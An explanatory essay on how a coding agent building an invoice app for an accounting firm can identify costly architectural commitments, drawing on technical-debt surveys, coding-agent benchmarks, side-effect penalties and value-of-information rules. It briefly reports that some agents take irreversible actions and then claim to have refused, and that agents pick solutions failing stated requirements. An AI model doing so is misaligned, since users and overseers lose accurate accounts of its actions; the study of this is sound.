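A less visible problem involves transactions, which are groups of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. When staff approve an invoice, the app might have to mark it as approved and subtract the amount from the client's budget. If the interface offers only "save invoice" and "save client", the app must call them one after the other, and a crash between the two calls leaves the budget wrong. Moving to a database with excellent transactions won't help, because the interface gives the approval screen no way to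 use them. The agent can avoid this by offering a single operation, "approve invoice", and having the storage module make both changes in one transaction. This is information hiding as Parnas meant it, because the interface's operations match the firm's work rather than the database's commands.

Query patterns, or how the app searches and combines its records, cause the firm the most trouble. The partners would switch databases to get cross-client reports. But if the interface can only list one client's invoices at a time, a report on the firm's 400 clients would need 400 requests with either database. The partners would gain nothing from the switch until someone added an operation for the report to the interface. An interface that suits both databases tends to offer only what both do well, and only one of them handles cross-client reports well.

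The agent shouldn't add reporting operations on the first afternoon, when nobody knows which reports the partners will want. It can make them easier to add later by keeping the interface small and all the storage code in one place. It can also tell the partners that the interface makes the store replaceable but doesn't provide reports.

### Where an interface saves the most

A storage interface mainly saves work on code and doesn't help with moving old records or retraining staff. In the invented example of the firm, code accounted for 45 of the switching cost of 70 before agents. With a 30% chance of a switch, an interface that removed all of that work would save an expected 13.5, more than its cost of 8. Once agents cut the code cost to 5, the same interface would save an expected 1.5. Agents also make the interface cheaper to write, but it would have to cost less than 1.5 to pay for itself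 on this basis.

An interface also helps an agent check its own rewrite. Tests that call "save this invoice" and "list the approved invoices" don't depend on which store the app uses, so the agent can run them on both the old store and the new one and compare the results. Bun's port had the same advantage on a larger scale. Since agents are better at writing code than at checking it, easier checking may now be the stronger reason to have an interface inside the app.

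Agents left the firm's bill of 7 for client integrations, where other companies connect to the app, unchanged. If the firm exports invoices each night in a format it defines, instead of letting the bookkeeping program read the vendor's store, it can change databases without asking anyone outside to change anything. That would save up to 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, more than the storage interface now saves on code. An agent with time to design only one interface carefully should therefore design the export format, and do it before the bookkeeping company connects to the app.

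## What studies of architectural debt show about costly decisions

A choice that ties an app to one vendor can slow ordinary changes, and so cost money, long before anyone wants to leave that vendor. Programmers call this technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) quotes his explanation that a little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt."

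The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to fix the code, and the interest is the extra work that each later change takes until the code is fixed. If the accounting firm's agent copies date-formatting code into two screens, the firm has a small debt that a developer can fix in minutes. Architectural technical debt is in the structure that the rest of the app depends on, as when several screens all rely on the vendor's record format.

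Suppose each new report costs the firm $500 more with the document store than it would with a relational database. If the partners want two reports a month, the interest is $12,000 a year, and the $22,500 switch would pay for itself in under two years. If they want two reports a year, the interest is only $1,000, and they should leave the debt alone. Unlike a bank loan, technical debt accrues interest only when someone changes the code it affects.

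### What practitioners blame

For the 2015 paper *Measure It?*, Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues asked software staff at two multinational companies and a US government research lab where their technical debt came from. Of the 1,831 people who started the survey, 536 answered every question. In one question, 544 people ranked 14 possible sources of debt, listed in random order, for their current project, and 54% of them put bad architecture choices in their top three. Bad architecture choices had a mean rank of 4.3, ahead of overly complex code at 6.0 and missing code documentation at 6.5.

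Respondents also gave examples in their own words. The researchers classed libraries and frameworks as architecture choices, so the category covers much of what a coding agent picks early in a project. One respondent described a platform that was not designed to scale, and moving it to a different kind of chip took about four person-years. In most of the examples, other people had made the decision long before, and it may well have looked right at the time.

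The survey went to more than 18,000 addresses, but only about 3% of recipients finished it, and those with painful debt were probably more likely to respond. The researchers also worked at an institute known for its work on architecture, which they acknowledge may have influenced the answers. However, respondents brought up architecture more than anything else, even in answer to open questions that didn't mention it.

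Besker and colleagues had 43 developers at six companies report repeatedly, over seven weeks, how much time they had lost to technical debt. The developers reported losing an average of 23% of their working time, or about nine hours in a 40-hour week, and the most common extra activity was additional testing. A company couldn't recover all of those hours by designing better at the start, because developers who report wasted time are comparing their system with an imagined one that has no debt, and building that system would have taken time too.

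### Debt that spreads

Besker and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Martini and Bosch that some architectural debt is contagious, meaning that it spreads to other parts of the system. Suppose the firm's nightly export reads the vendor's store directly. When the auditors ask for their own export, the agent copies that approach because the existing code contains no other. A later switch must change both exports, so the principal has grown along with the interest.

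The developers in the 2019 study had to introduce new debt in a quarter of the cases where they ran into existing debt. At that rate, a problem they ran into four times a year would lead to one new problem a year on average. If they ran into each new problem just as often, the number of problems would double every year. This is only an illustration, because the study didn't follow individual problems. Debt in rarely changed code would spread much more slowly. The interview evidence in this field is also small. A related case study of architecture and debt by Martini and colleagues had 25 participants, according to *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021).

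Two studies used records of actual changes, which don't depend on anyone's memory. MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016) measured coupling, or how tightly components depend on one another, which is closely related to propagation cost. In the two large systems they studied, tightly coupled components took significantly more work on defects than loosely coupled ones. Xiao and colleagues (2016) found that in seven open-source projects, a few groups of connected files that took a lot of work to maintain accounted for a large share of all maintenance. Neither result proves that coupling causes the extra work, since the most connected files often do the most important jobs, which could also explain it.

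### Which decisions turn costly, and how late

Ernst and colleagues' survey roughly ranks kinds of decisions by how often they lead to debt, but it gives less information about when the debt causes problems. In the table, only the timing for architecture comes from the survey. The other two timings are inferences from the nature of the problem.

| Kind of decision | Mean rank among 14 sources of debt | When the cost tends to appear |
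|---|---|---|
| Architecture, including frameworks and libraries | 4.3 | Often years later, when needs change |
| Overly complex code | 6.0 | The next time someone edits that code |
| Missing code documentation | 6.5 | When someone new takes over |

Among people working on systems at least six years old, 89% agreed that architectural issues were a significant source of debt, compared with 80% of those working on systems less than three years old. This difference is consistent with architectural debt becoming more apparent as systems age.

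A few of the respondents' examples suggest that architectural decisions also differ in how soon they cause trouble. A mistake in how a program is divided shows up with the next related feature. One team had put its messaging code in the wrong layer, and every new user role then took more work than it should have. A platform choice creates extra work with each upgrade, as one respondent complained about following the life cycle of Microsoft's products. Database decisions may take longest to cause trouble, because the data has to pile up first. One respondent described a time more than ten years earlier when the operational database had grown too large to perform well.

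There is little evidence on any single choice of framework or database. Each of those examples is one person's story, and the survey's category for architecture combines framework choices with many others. A survey about debt also mostly collects the choices that went badly. Complaints from 50 teams about their document store would suggest a much higher risk if 100 teams had chosen one than if 10,000 had, and Ernst and colleagues didn't ask how many teams had made each choice. So the 54% is not the chance that an architecture choice turns costly, and the accounting firm can't use it in place of the 30% chance, assumed earlier, that the partners will need cross-client reports.

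### Agents that extend their own code

In professional teams, the harm from early decisions can take years to appear. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar process over a much shorter period by making agents build on their own early choices. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent must choose the code's structure itself. It never sees the tests.

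In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches based on the structure of the code, such as finding any function call that passes the same value twice. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Putting the code that handles each language behind an interface from the start lets the agent add new languages one at a time.

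The first checkpoint doesn't mention other languages, so a programmer who follows YAGNI could reasonably write for Python alone. Orlanski and colleagues also dropped candidate problems that didn't meaningfully test design decisions. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when an early choice matters, but not how often early choices matter in ordinary projects.

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict pass rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all its tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, strictly passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and its rate was 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints. Across the models, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times between the first and the last, while the share of the code that agents changed fell from 97% early to 30% late.

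#### How the benchmark measures erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. They first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple branch. SLOC is the number of lines of source code. The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity.

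Suppose the invoice app has three functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each, and one approval function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, and the approval function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Only the approval function is above the limit, so the erosion is 120 ÷ 180, or about 0.67.

That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average for 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the open-source projects. The comparison is imperfect because those projects had been maintained for much longer, and the sampled versions of a project could be months apart. Still, some of the agents' code clearly deteriorated. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 gradually expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240, with a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven settings.

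Erosion doesn't measure commitment to a vendor or a framework. If an agent split the approval function into several small ones, the app's erosion would fall to zero, but the firm would depend on the document store as much as before. Erosion also predicted trouble poorly. Its correlation was only 0.17 with the cost of the next checkpoint and close to zero with the next pass rate. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with the next checkpoint's cost, at 0.50. Much of the 2.2-fold rise may therefore have come from the agents having longer programs to read, and a well-structured program would have grown too.

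#### Better prompts and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid wasteful code, oversized functions and long chains of conditions. With this prompt, average erosion over whole runs was 34% lower for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% lower for GPT-5.4 and 57% lower for GPT-5.5. The paper gives conflicting figures for how far better prompts reduce initial erosion, with up to a third in the abstract and up to 62.3% in the summary of results. The whole-run averages can't show which is right.

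GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below that of the human projects. But its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most prompts and models, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. An instruction to write clean code apparently improves the initial code more than the later decisions.

Models released since then have made little progress on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page with 16.3%, having passed three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 14.3% and its Fable 5.1 scored 13.3%. The strict score makes these models look worse than they are, since one old mistake can fail every later checkpoint. Opus 5.5 passed the tests of a checkpoint's core requirements 74% of the time.

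Opus 5.5 wrote tidier code when given more computing effort, but the code was no more correct. Raising its effort setting from medium to extra high cut its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, while its strict score fell slightly, to 12.8%. The change also quadrupled the cost of a checkpoint, to about $4.

### Established projects that adopted agents

The benchmark's agents worked alone on new programs. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 151 open-source Java projects that people had been developing for more than six years on average. Of these, 74 had adopted a coding agent, identified by configuration files and signatures on code changes. The other 77 were similar but had no such signs. The study followed the projects for six months before and after adoption, and compared the change in the adopters with the change in the others over the same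 months.

A tool called Arcan counted architectural smells, which are patterns of dependence that tend to make a program hard to maintain, such as a group of packages that depend on each other in a circle. The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% in the projects that adopted agents, relative to the others. It fell because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells barely changed (up 1.1%).

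This result is encouraging for teams with an established structure, but it is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells may have increased almost as fast as the code. Six months is also short compared with the years that Ernst and colleagues' respondents described.

Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but have not tested, that agents write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries that people drew. They cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, in which warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. The amount of code rose by 28.6%, so the number of warnings per line hardly changed, but complexity grew faster than the code. A follow-up by Agarwal and colleagues found larger effects on quality for autonomous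 agents than for assistants built into an editor.

Those boundaries don't exist yet when the accounting firm's agent starts work. Larsen and Moghaddam name new projects as one of the most valuable subjects for further research. Their measure would also miss the firm's main risk, because an app that reaches one vendor's store through a single tidy package may have no architectural smells and still be expensive to move.

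### Whether a prompt or a reviewer can change the structure

A user might hope that good instructions can make up for an agent's poor choice of framework. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) tested how far instructions change the structure of code under two Java frameworks. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 successive changes to a single function in two versions of a sample veterinary-clinic app, one built with each framework. In Spring, which is widely used, the agent could put each new rule anywhere, and often added it to the same piece of code. In OfficeFloor, each rule became a separate small function, and a configuration file connected the functions.

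Sagenschneider tested five conditions, running each ten times for both frameworks, for a total of 6,000 changes. In the first, the agent received only the change request. The second added a request for well-structured code, and the third used an automatic quality check that could trigger a rewrite. In the fourth, the prompt included the formula used to score the code's structure. In the fifth, a second AI agent reviewed each change, and the first agent acted on the review.

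Total complexity varied by only 7% to 20% across all conditions and both frameworks, depending on the measure. Its location in the code varied much more, at least in Spring. With no special instructions, 34% of all changes to the Spring version were in a single file, and the scoring formula reduced this to 12%. The OfficeFloor version's figure was 11% with no special instructions, and neither the prompts nor the quality check changed it much. Only the AI reviewer had a larger effect, raising it to 15% by proposing that the agent combine related functions.

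Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a single framework choice, and it suggests that a framework can determine the structure of later code more firmly than a prompt can. However, the OfficeFloor project's guide told the agent to write small functions, while the Spring project's guide asked only for ordinary conventions, so the guides may explain some of the difference. Sagenschneider, who created OfficeFloor, acknowledges this problem and his own interest in the result.

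The findings that go against that interest are more persuasive. On average, a change to the Spring version cost $0.15 less and took 48 seconds less, and a fresh agent could recover slightly more of the rules by reading its code. The more evenly spread structure brought no overall benefit within 60 changes. It might over a longer period, but its advocates still have to show that.

Attempts to improve the structure also tended to cause failures. In the last 12 changes, the Spring version passed all the tests so far 27% of the time without special instructions, but only 3% with either the scoring formula or the AI reviewer. For OfficeFloor, the reviewer cut the rate from 33% to 13%. The automatic quality check instead raised Spring's rate slightly, to 31%. In every condition, at least 98% of the new rules worked when the agent added them, and almost all the failures came from older rules that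 stopped working.

### From professional teams to agents and their users

Figures from professional teams may not apply to an app that an agent builds and maintains, and some are doubtful even for those teams. In an earlier survey by the same research group, 258 software practitioners estimated that technical debt wasted 36% of development time, far more than the 23% that developers gave in repeated reports. The two samples differed in their roles, which may explain part of the gap, but a single estimate from memory could easily be too high. Memory may also distort how people rank the causes of debt. They probably remember a painful database migration better than a hundred small delays, and they may find it easier to blame a former colleague's code than their own.

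Age and size are also hard to separate in human projects, because old systems tend to be large and to have had many developers. Agents weaken that link by writing a lot of code quickly. If the extra work caused by architectural debt grows with the size of the code, the firm's app could face it within months, but if that work comes from changes in the business, such as the merger, it will take as long to appear as it would with human programmers.

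Forgotten decisions may cause trouble sooner for agents than for human engineers. Ernst and colleagues' respondents gave many examples of engineers who didn't know about a critical earlier decision, often because someone else had made it years before. In *SlopCodeBench* and in all five of Sagenschneider's conditions, the agent began every change with no memory of the last one, so it was in the same position as those engineers by the second change. Agents that keep notes between sessions should do better than the agents in these experiments.

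Estimates of the interest on architectural debt that are based on working hours are probably too high for a project where agents do the work. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per checkpoint, and even if later changes cost several times as much, the accounting firm would hardly notice. Agents can also help reduce the debt. On Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well an agent can redesign a failing production system, Fable 5 scored 91, and human senior engineers scored 89 and 96.

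For the partners, the larger problem may be features that stop working. The professionals surveyed could recognise debt in code, and Besker and colleagues gave their participants material explaining it. The partners can't read the code, so they would judge a change by trying it. If they ask for a new approval rule, they will test that rule and most likely find that it works. They may not check whether the app still subtracts approved invoices from each client's budget, and could first learn from a client that it has stopped doing so. In a survey, such users might rank lost records and broken features well above complex code as sources of debt, unlike the professionals.

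## How an agent can tell a costly commitment from a routine one

Surveys of architectural debt rank broad kinds of decisions. The accounting firm's agent has one particular plan in front of it and must find the few choices in it that could bind the firm. No published method does the whole job. The following procedure combines steps from several studies, and nobody has tested the combination:

1. List the decisions in the plan or code change, including ones that name no technology.
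2. Find a real alternative to each.
3. Estimate how likely this user is to prefer that alternative.
4. Estimate the cost of switching to it now and in a year.
5. Find the event after which that cost jumps.

An agent has to identify a costly commitment before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when to hold back, found that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A good time to check is just before writing code, when, as Wang and Zhang note in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent has made many of its choices but has not yet built on them.

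### Listing the decisions

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the code relies on but the prompt doesn't state, where a different choice would also have satisfied the prompt but changed how the program behaves. For example, a prompt might ask for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. A typical answer keeps the sessions in the program's memory, so restarting the app would log everyone out.

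Wu's system has a model list such assumptions, each with a realistic alternative. On 180 short tasks with 676 known assumptions, the best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.82 when it only had to get the category right, and 0.66 when it also had to identify the same decision. F1 combines the share of real assumptions found with the share of reported ones that are real. The models did worst on security and on persistence (how a program stores its data), though only about seven tasks involved persistence. Storage decisions can be easy to miss in code. For example, `users = {}` creates an empty table of users in memory, so the app will lose its list of users when it stops, but a search for product names wouldn't find that line.

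An agent's own account of its decisions is also incomplete. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a plugin for Claude Code that extracts decisions from the agent's final report and has another model review the code changes without reading that report. Across 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions. Of these, 116 appeared only in the independent review and 89 only in the agent's own account, so using both finds more decisions than using either alone. In one demonstration, the extra work added $0.23 to a coding bill of $0.47. The counts don't show how many of the decisions a developer would have cared about.

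The wording of the question can matter too. Wang and Zhang studied agents that consider a solution that meets a requirement but then choose one that doesn't. They told the agent that the task's writers might revise it, and asked it to advise those writers on where it had decided to depart from the text. The agent then rechecked each departure. With this method, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 49.6% of 113 long tasks. When they asked directly, without the adviser's role, it solved 43.4%, the same as with no question. The difference is seven tasks in single runs, and the firm's request says nothing about databases, so the agent has no text on them to depart from. Still, asking the agent what it would want the partner to clarify takes little effort and may reveal an option that it considered and dropped.

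Project files give quicker signals. A new entry in the dependency list shows that the agent has brought in an outside library, and a new schema file fixes the layout of the records. But the agents that Twist and Zhang studied imported libraries in 29.5% of their pull requests and seldom added a new dependency, so a check for new dependencies would miss an agent that spreads the vendor's library through ten more files. Many document stores also don't need a schema file, so the layout of the firm's invoices might exist only in the code that writes them.

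Some decisions do not appear in the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had models check 109 repositories against 980 decision records, which are short notes of what a team chose, what it rejected and why. The models were accurate when the code showed whether the team had kept to a decision, but did worse when the answer depended on how the team ran the software or on knowledge inside the organisation. The permanent location of the firm's database is a setting outside the code, so the agent should list what it configures as well as what it writes.

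### Comparing several solutions

An agent can find alternatives automatically through disagreement sampling, which means generating several solutions to the same request and comparing them. If the solutions differ in a way that matters, the request probably didn't specify which to choose.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version for code. It has a model write several programs for a request and runs them all on the same test inputs. If the outputs match, it treats the request as clear. If they differ, it groups the programs by output and has the model write questions about the differences. For a request to sort a list, it might ask whether the order should be ascending or descending. With ten people answering such questions, GPT-4's success rate on 427 short Python problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. However, the participants had seen tests with the expected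 outputs, so unlike the partner at the accounting firm, they could look up what the program should do.

Programs may also disagree because one of them has a bug. CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues released in October 2026, therefore starts by generating a broad set of questions about the request. It writes two plausible answers to each and drops any question that is irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of an answer's three programs agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers produce different stable outputs for at least one input.

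For the invoice app, one question might be whether a client may upload the same invoice twice. If three programs reject the second copy and the other three accept it, CONTRA keeps the question. It then asks up to five questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 80 complete programming requests and 419 incomplete ones, for which the benchmark lists the questions worth asking. The table shows averages over four models. In Ask-or-Assume, a second agent decides when the first should ask.

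| Method | Share of its questions worth asking | Share of worthwhile questions asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA did best on every measure but missed more than 60% of the worthwhile questions. Better questions improved the programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests using CONTRA, compared with 64.0% using ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when the model decided alone.

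The larger problem for early technical choices is that CONTRA compares what programs do today. An invoice app on a document store and one on a relational database should return the same invoices, so CONTRA would probably discard the question of which to use. Fang and colleagues note that failing the check doesn't prove two versions equivalent. An agent could adapt the test by adding a plausible later request, such as a cross-client report, to both versions and comparing how much work the change takes in each.

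### Why samples can agree on the wrong default

Comparing samples won't reveal a choice that every sample makes the same way. *The default answer*, a blog post by Brief, which sells software that gives agents a firm's own decisions, describes three runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 added rate limiting, a cap on how often each user can send requests, to a simple message service. By its own account, the model made the same 12 unrequested choices in every run, and the results differed only in the wording of one error message. In all three, the model treated each internet address as one user. In the accounting firm's app, everyone in a client's office might then share one limit, and one employee's batch of uploads could lock out the others.

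The three runs used one model with one set of training data, so their agreement mostly reflects what is common in that data and is not evidence of how the firm's clients work. Brief's trial is tiny and favors Brief's own product, but larger studies support the same conclusion. In *MigrateLib* (2025), three older models repeated the same library migrations ten times, and two runs on the same file differed on average by only 4.0% to 6.6% of its lines. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that pairing model-written programs improved reliability less than it would have if the programs failed independently.

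Using different models should reveal more alternatives, since Claude Code, Codex and Cursor often chose different vendors in Armature's sessions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends such comparisons and treats a significant divergence as a warning that the request needs clarifying. But models from different companies can also share a default, so it is more dependable to impose the alternative, as CONTRA does with its two answers. The agent would assume that the firm had asked for a relational database and work out what would change.

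To estimate how likely the firm is to prefer that alternative, the agent can identify what would make it the better choice and look for evidence of that in the request and the firm's files. For example, a relational database is better if the partners will want cross-client reports, and a merger makes that more likely. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agent can only guess, but a rough range is often enough, as it was in the firm's earlier calculations.

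### Earlier attempts to penalise lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward, tried years ago to measure how much an action limits what can be done later. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. A simple remedy is to penalise the robot if it can no longer return to the starting state, but the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

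Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage:

d(x; x′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σₛ max( R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here x is the current state and x′ is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. S is the set of all possible states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to state s. It ranges from 0, if the agent can't get there, to 1, if it is already there. The penalty d is the average loss of reachability, and β sets its weight.

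Suppose the invoice app has four possible future states, and each step needed to reach one multiplies its R by 0.9. If the relational version is one step from the baseline but ten steps from the document store, committing to the document store lowers that version's R from 0.9 to about 0.35. If the other three states are unaffected, the penalty is 0.55 ÷ 4, or about 0.14.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation:

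PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

In these formulas, s is the current state and R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still expect under an extra goal i after taking that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE stops the units of reward from mattering, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The extra goals were random, yet as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. The method passed the tests in all five of Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, while relative reachability passed in three.

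Later work tried to extend these ideas to larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more complex game environment and warned that both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to that game with a single random goal, and the agent avoided many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, treating all of them as equally likely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extended the penalty to arbitrary scores, such as ratings by smaller models.

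None of these formulas carries over directly to the invoice app. Nobody can list all the states of a software project, and weighting all futures equally would give most of the influence to ones the firm will never care about. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline, because every working app differs enormously from having none. The useful comparison is between two ways of building the app. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that an agent has no incentive to disable its off switch. It might therefore penalise an agent for adding a storage interface that makes databases easier to swap.

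The underlying idea is still useful if the agent weights each future by the chance that this user will want it, rather than equally, and measures the effort of reaching it rather than the number of steps.

### Estimating the cost of going back

An agent can start estimating how much work it would take to reverse a choice in a year by counting the parts that depend on it, as in a design structure matrix. These counts can be wrong. On human-checked examples, Wu's best method found the right region of code for 64% of assumptions. When the system changed one assumption and regenerated only the code linked to it, 83% of the programs still compiled, whereas all of them compiled under less targeted methods. Most failures occurred because changing one decision broke the code for another.

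Storing data is often the first step that makes a technical choice much harder to reverse. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, notes that textbooks advise designers to get the layout of tables right before adding any data, but the need for a change often arises afterwards. Somebody then has to write a program to move the records. Changing to a different kind of database is harder still, and *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) finds that support for systematic data migration remains limited. The number of records is easy to check but a weak signal of difficulty, since 10,000 consistent invoices may be less work to move than 200 that lack a client number.

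A choice becomes even harder to reverse once outsiders have seen or acted on it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly: the earlier state was saved in full, the person or agent restoring it can do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper's experiments show that a saved copy alone isn't enough. Restoring an old file wiped out later edits, and deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added. If the firm restored its database to its state on the first afternoon, it would likewise lose every invoice uploaded since.

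The agent can list the web addresses, exports and interfaces it opens to outsiders, but it can't tell from the code who uses them. Server logs show some users, but not a client's employee who copies figures from an exported file into a spreadsheet. Opinions on reversibility differ even for single actions. A reviewer working with AI help agreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft rating for only 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen the change. An agent's estimate should therefore state who it assumes is using the app.

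The most direct test is a trial migration. The agent copies the project, fills the copy with a made-up year of invoices, switches the database and records how much work the switch took. A trial can make the migration look easier than it is. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly moved the rules stated explicitly in old code but dropped others hidden in optional parameters and configuration values. One of the lost rules stopped users from deleting certain codes, which the program loaded from its database at startup. If a trial drops such a rule and no test covers it, the migration will seem both easy and successful. The copy also has no clients uploading during the switch and no bookkeeping company to wait for, so the agent should treat the recorded work as a minimum.

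### Nine choices in the invoice app

The table applies the procedure to nine choices in the firm's app, assuming that agents do the rewriting. Costs are in thousands of dollars. The costs and chances are invented, except for the database's, which are the earlier figures of $22,500 and 30%. On the first afternoon, the agent could change any of the nine for less than $100.

| Choice | Sign in the first code change | When the cost jumps | Cost in a year | Chance of a change | Expected cost |
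|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database engine | New dependency | First client upload | 22.5 | 30% | 6.75 |
| How money is stored | Type of one field | First export | 14 | 40% | 5.6 |
| Record identifiers | One line | First export or shared link | 12 | 30% | 3.6 |
| Login | New dependency | First client registers | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Web framework | New dependency | Grows with the code | 7 | 5% | 0.35 |
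| Styling library | New dependency | Grows with the code | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| File storage | New dependency | First client upload | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Language | Every file | Grows with the code | 9 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Test runner | New dependency | Grows with the tests | 0.5 | 5% | 0.03 |

A check for new dependencies would flag the styling library and the test runner but miss the money format and the identifiers. The three choices that add no dependency account for about half the total expected cost.

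The money format can be hard to change later, even though it is only the type of one field. Many programs store amounts as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In floating point, 1.10 plus 2.20 gives 3.3000000000000003, so a check that an invoice's lines add up to its total could reject a correct invoice for $3.30. The usual alternative is to store whole cents. But after a year of nightly exports, the bookkeeping program is set up to read amounts in dollars. If the app began sending cents without warning, that program would read 1250, meaning $12.50, as $1,250.

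A single line of code can determine the identifiers. In the message service that Brief used, the original code numbers each new message by counting the stored messages and adding one. This works until somebody deletes a record. If the firm has invoices 1 to 5 and deletes number 3, four remain, so the next invoice is also numbered 5. A merger would cause a similar clash, because both practices would have an invoice number 1. By then, the old numbers would be in clients' saved links and the bookkeeping program's records. Client integrations cost the firm $7,000 for either change, at least half of each bill.

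The language would be harder to replace than the login system, but the partners have little reason to ever change it. File storage stays easy to replace if the agent uses a service with the S3 interface, which many other providers also support.

Disagreement sampling might catch the money format if a test included amounts like $1.10 and $2.20, and the identifiers if a test deleted an invoice. It would miss the database unless the agent also tried a later request. Once the agent has noticed the money format and the identifiers, it can usually settle both alone, since whole cents and random identifiers suit nearly every invoice app and add almost no work on the first day. The right database and login system depend on things the partners know, such as whether the merger is likely and whether clients would rather sign in with their employers' accounts.

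## When an agent should ask

The accounting firm's agent can learn what the partners know by asking, but every question takes a partner's time and may hold up the work. Decision theory has a standard rule for this trade-off, which is to ask when the value of information exceeds the cost of interrupting. The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent learns a fact before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, wrote the rule for AI agents in this form:

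V(b) = max over a of EU(a | b)

VoI(q) = Σ over y of [ p(y) × V(b_y) ] − V(b)

Ask q if VoI(q) − c > 0

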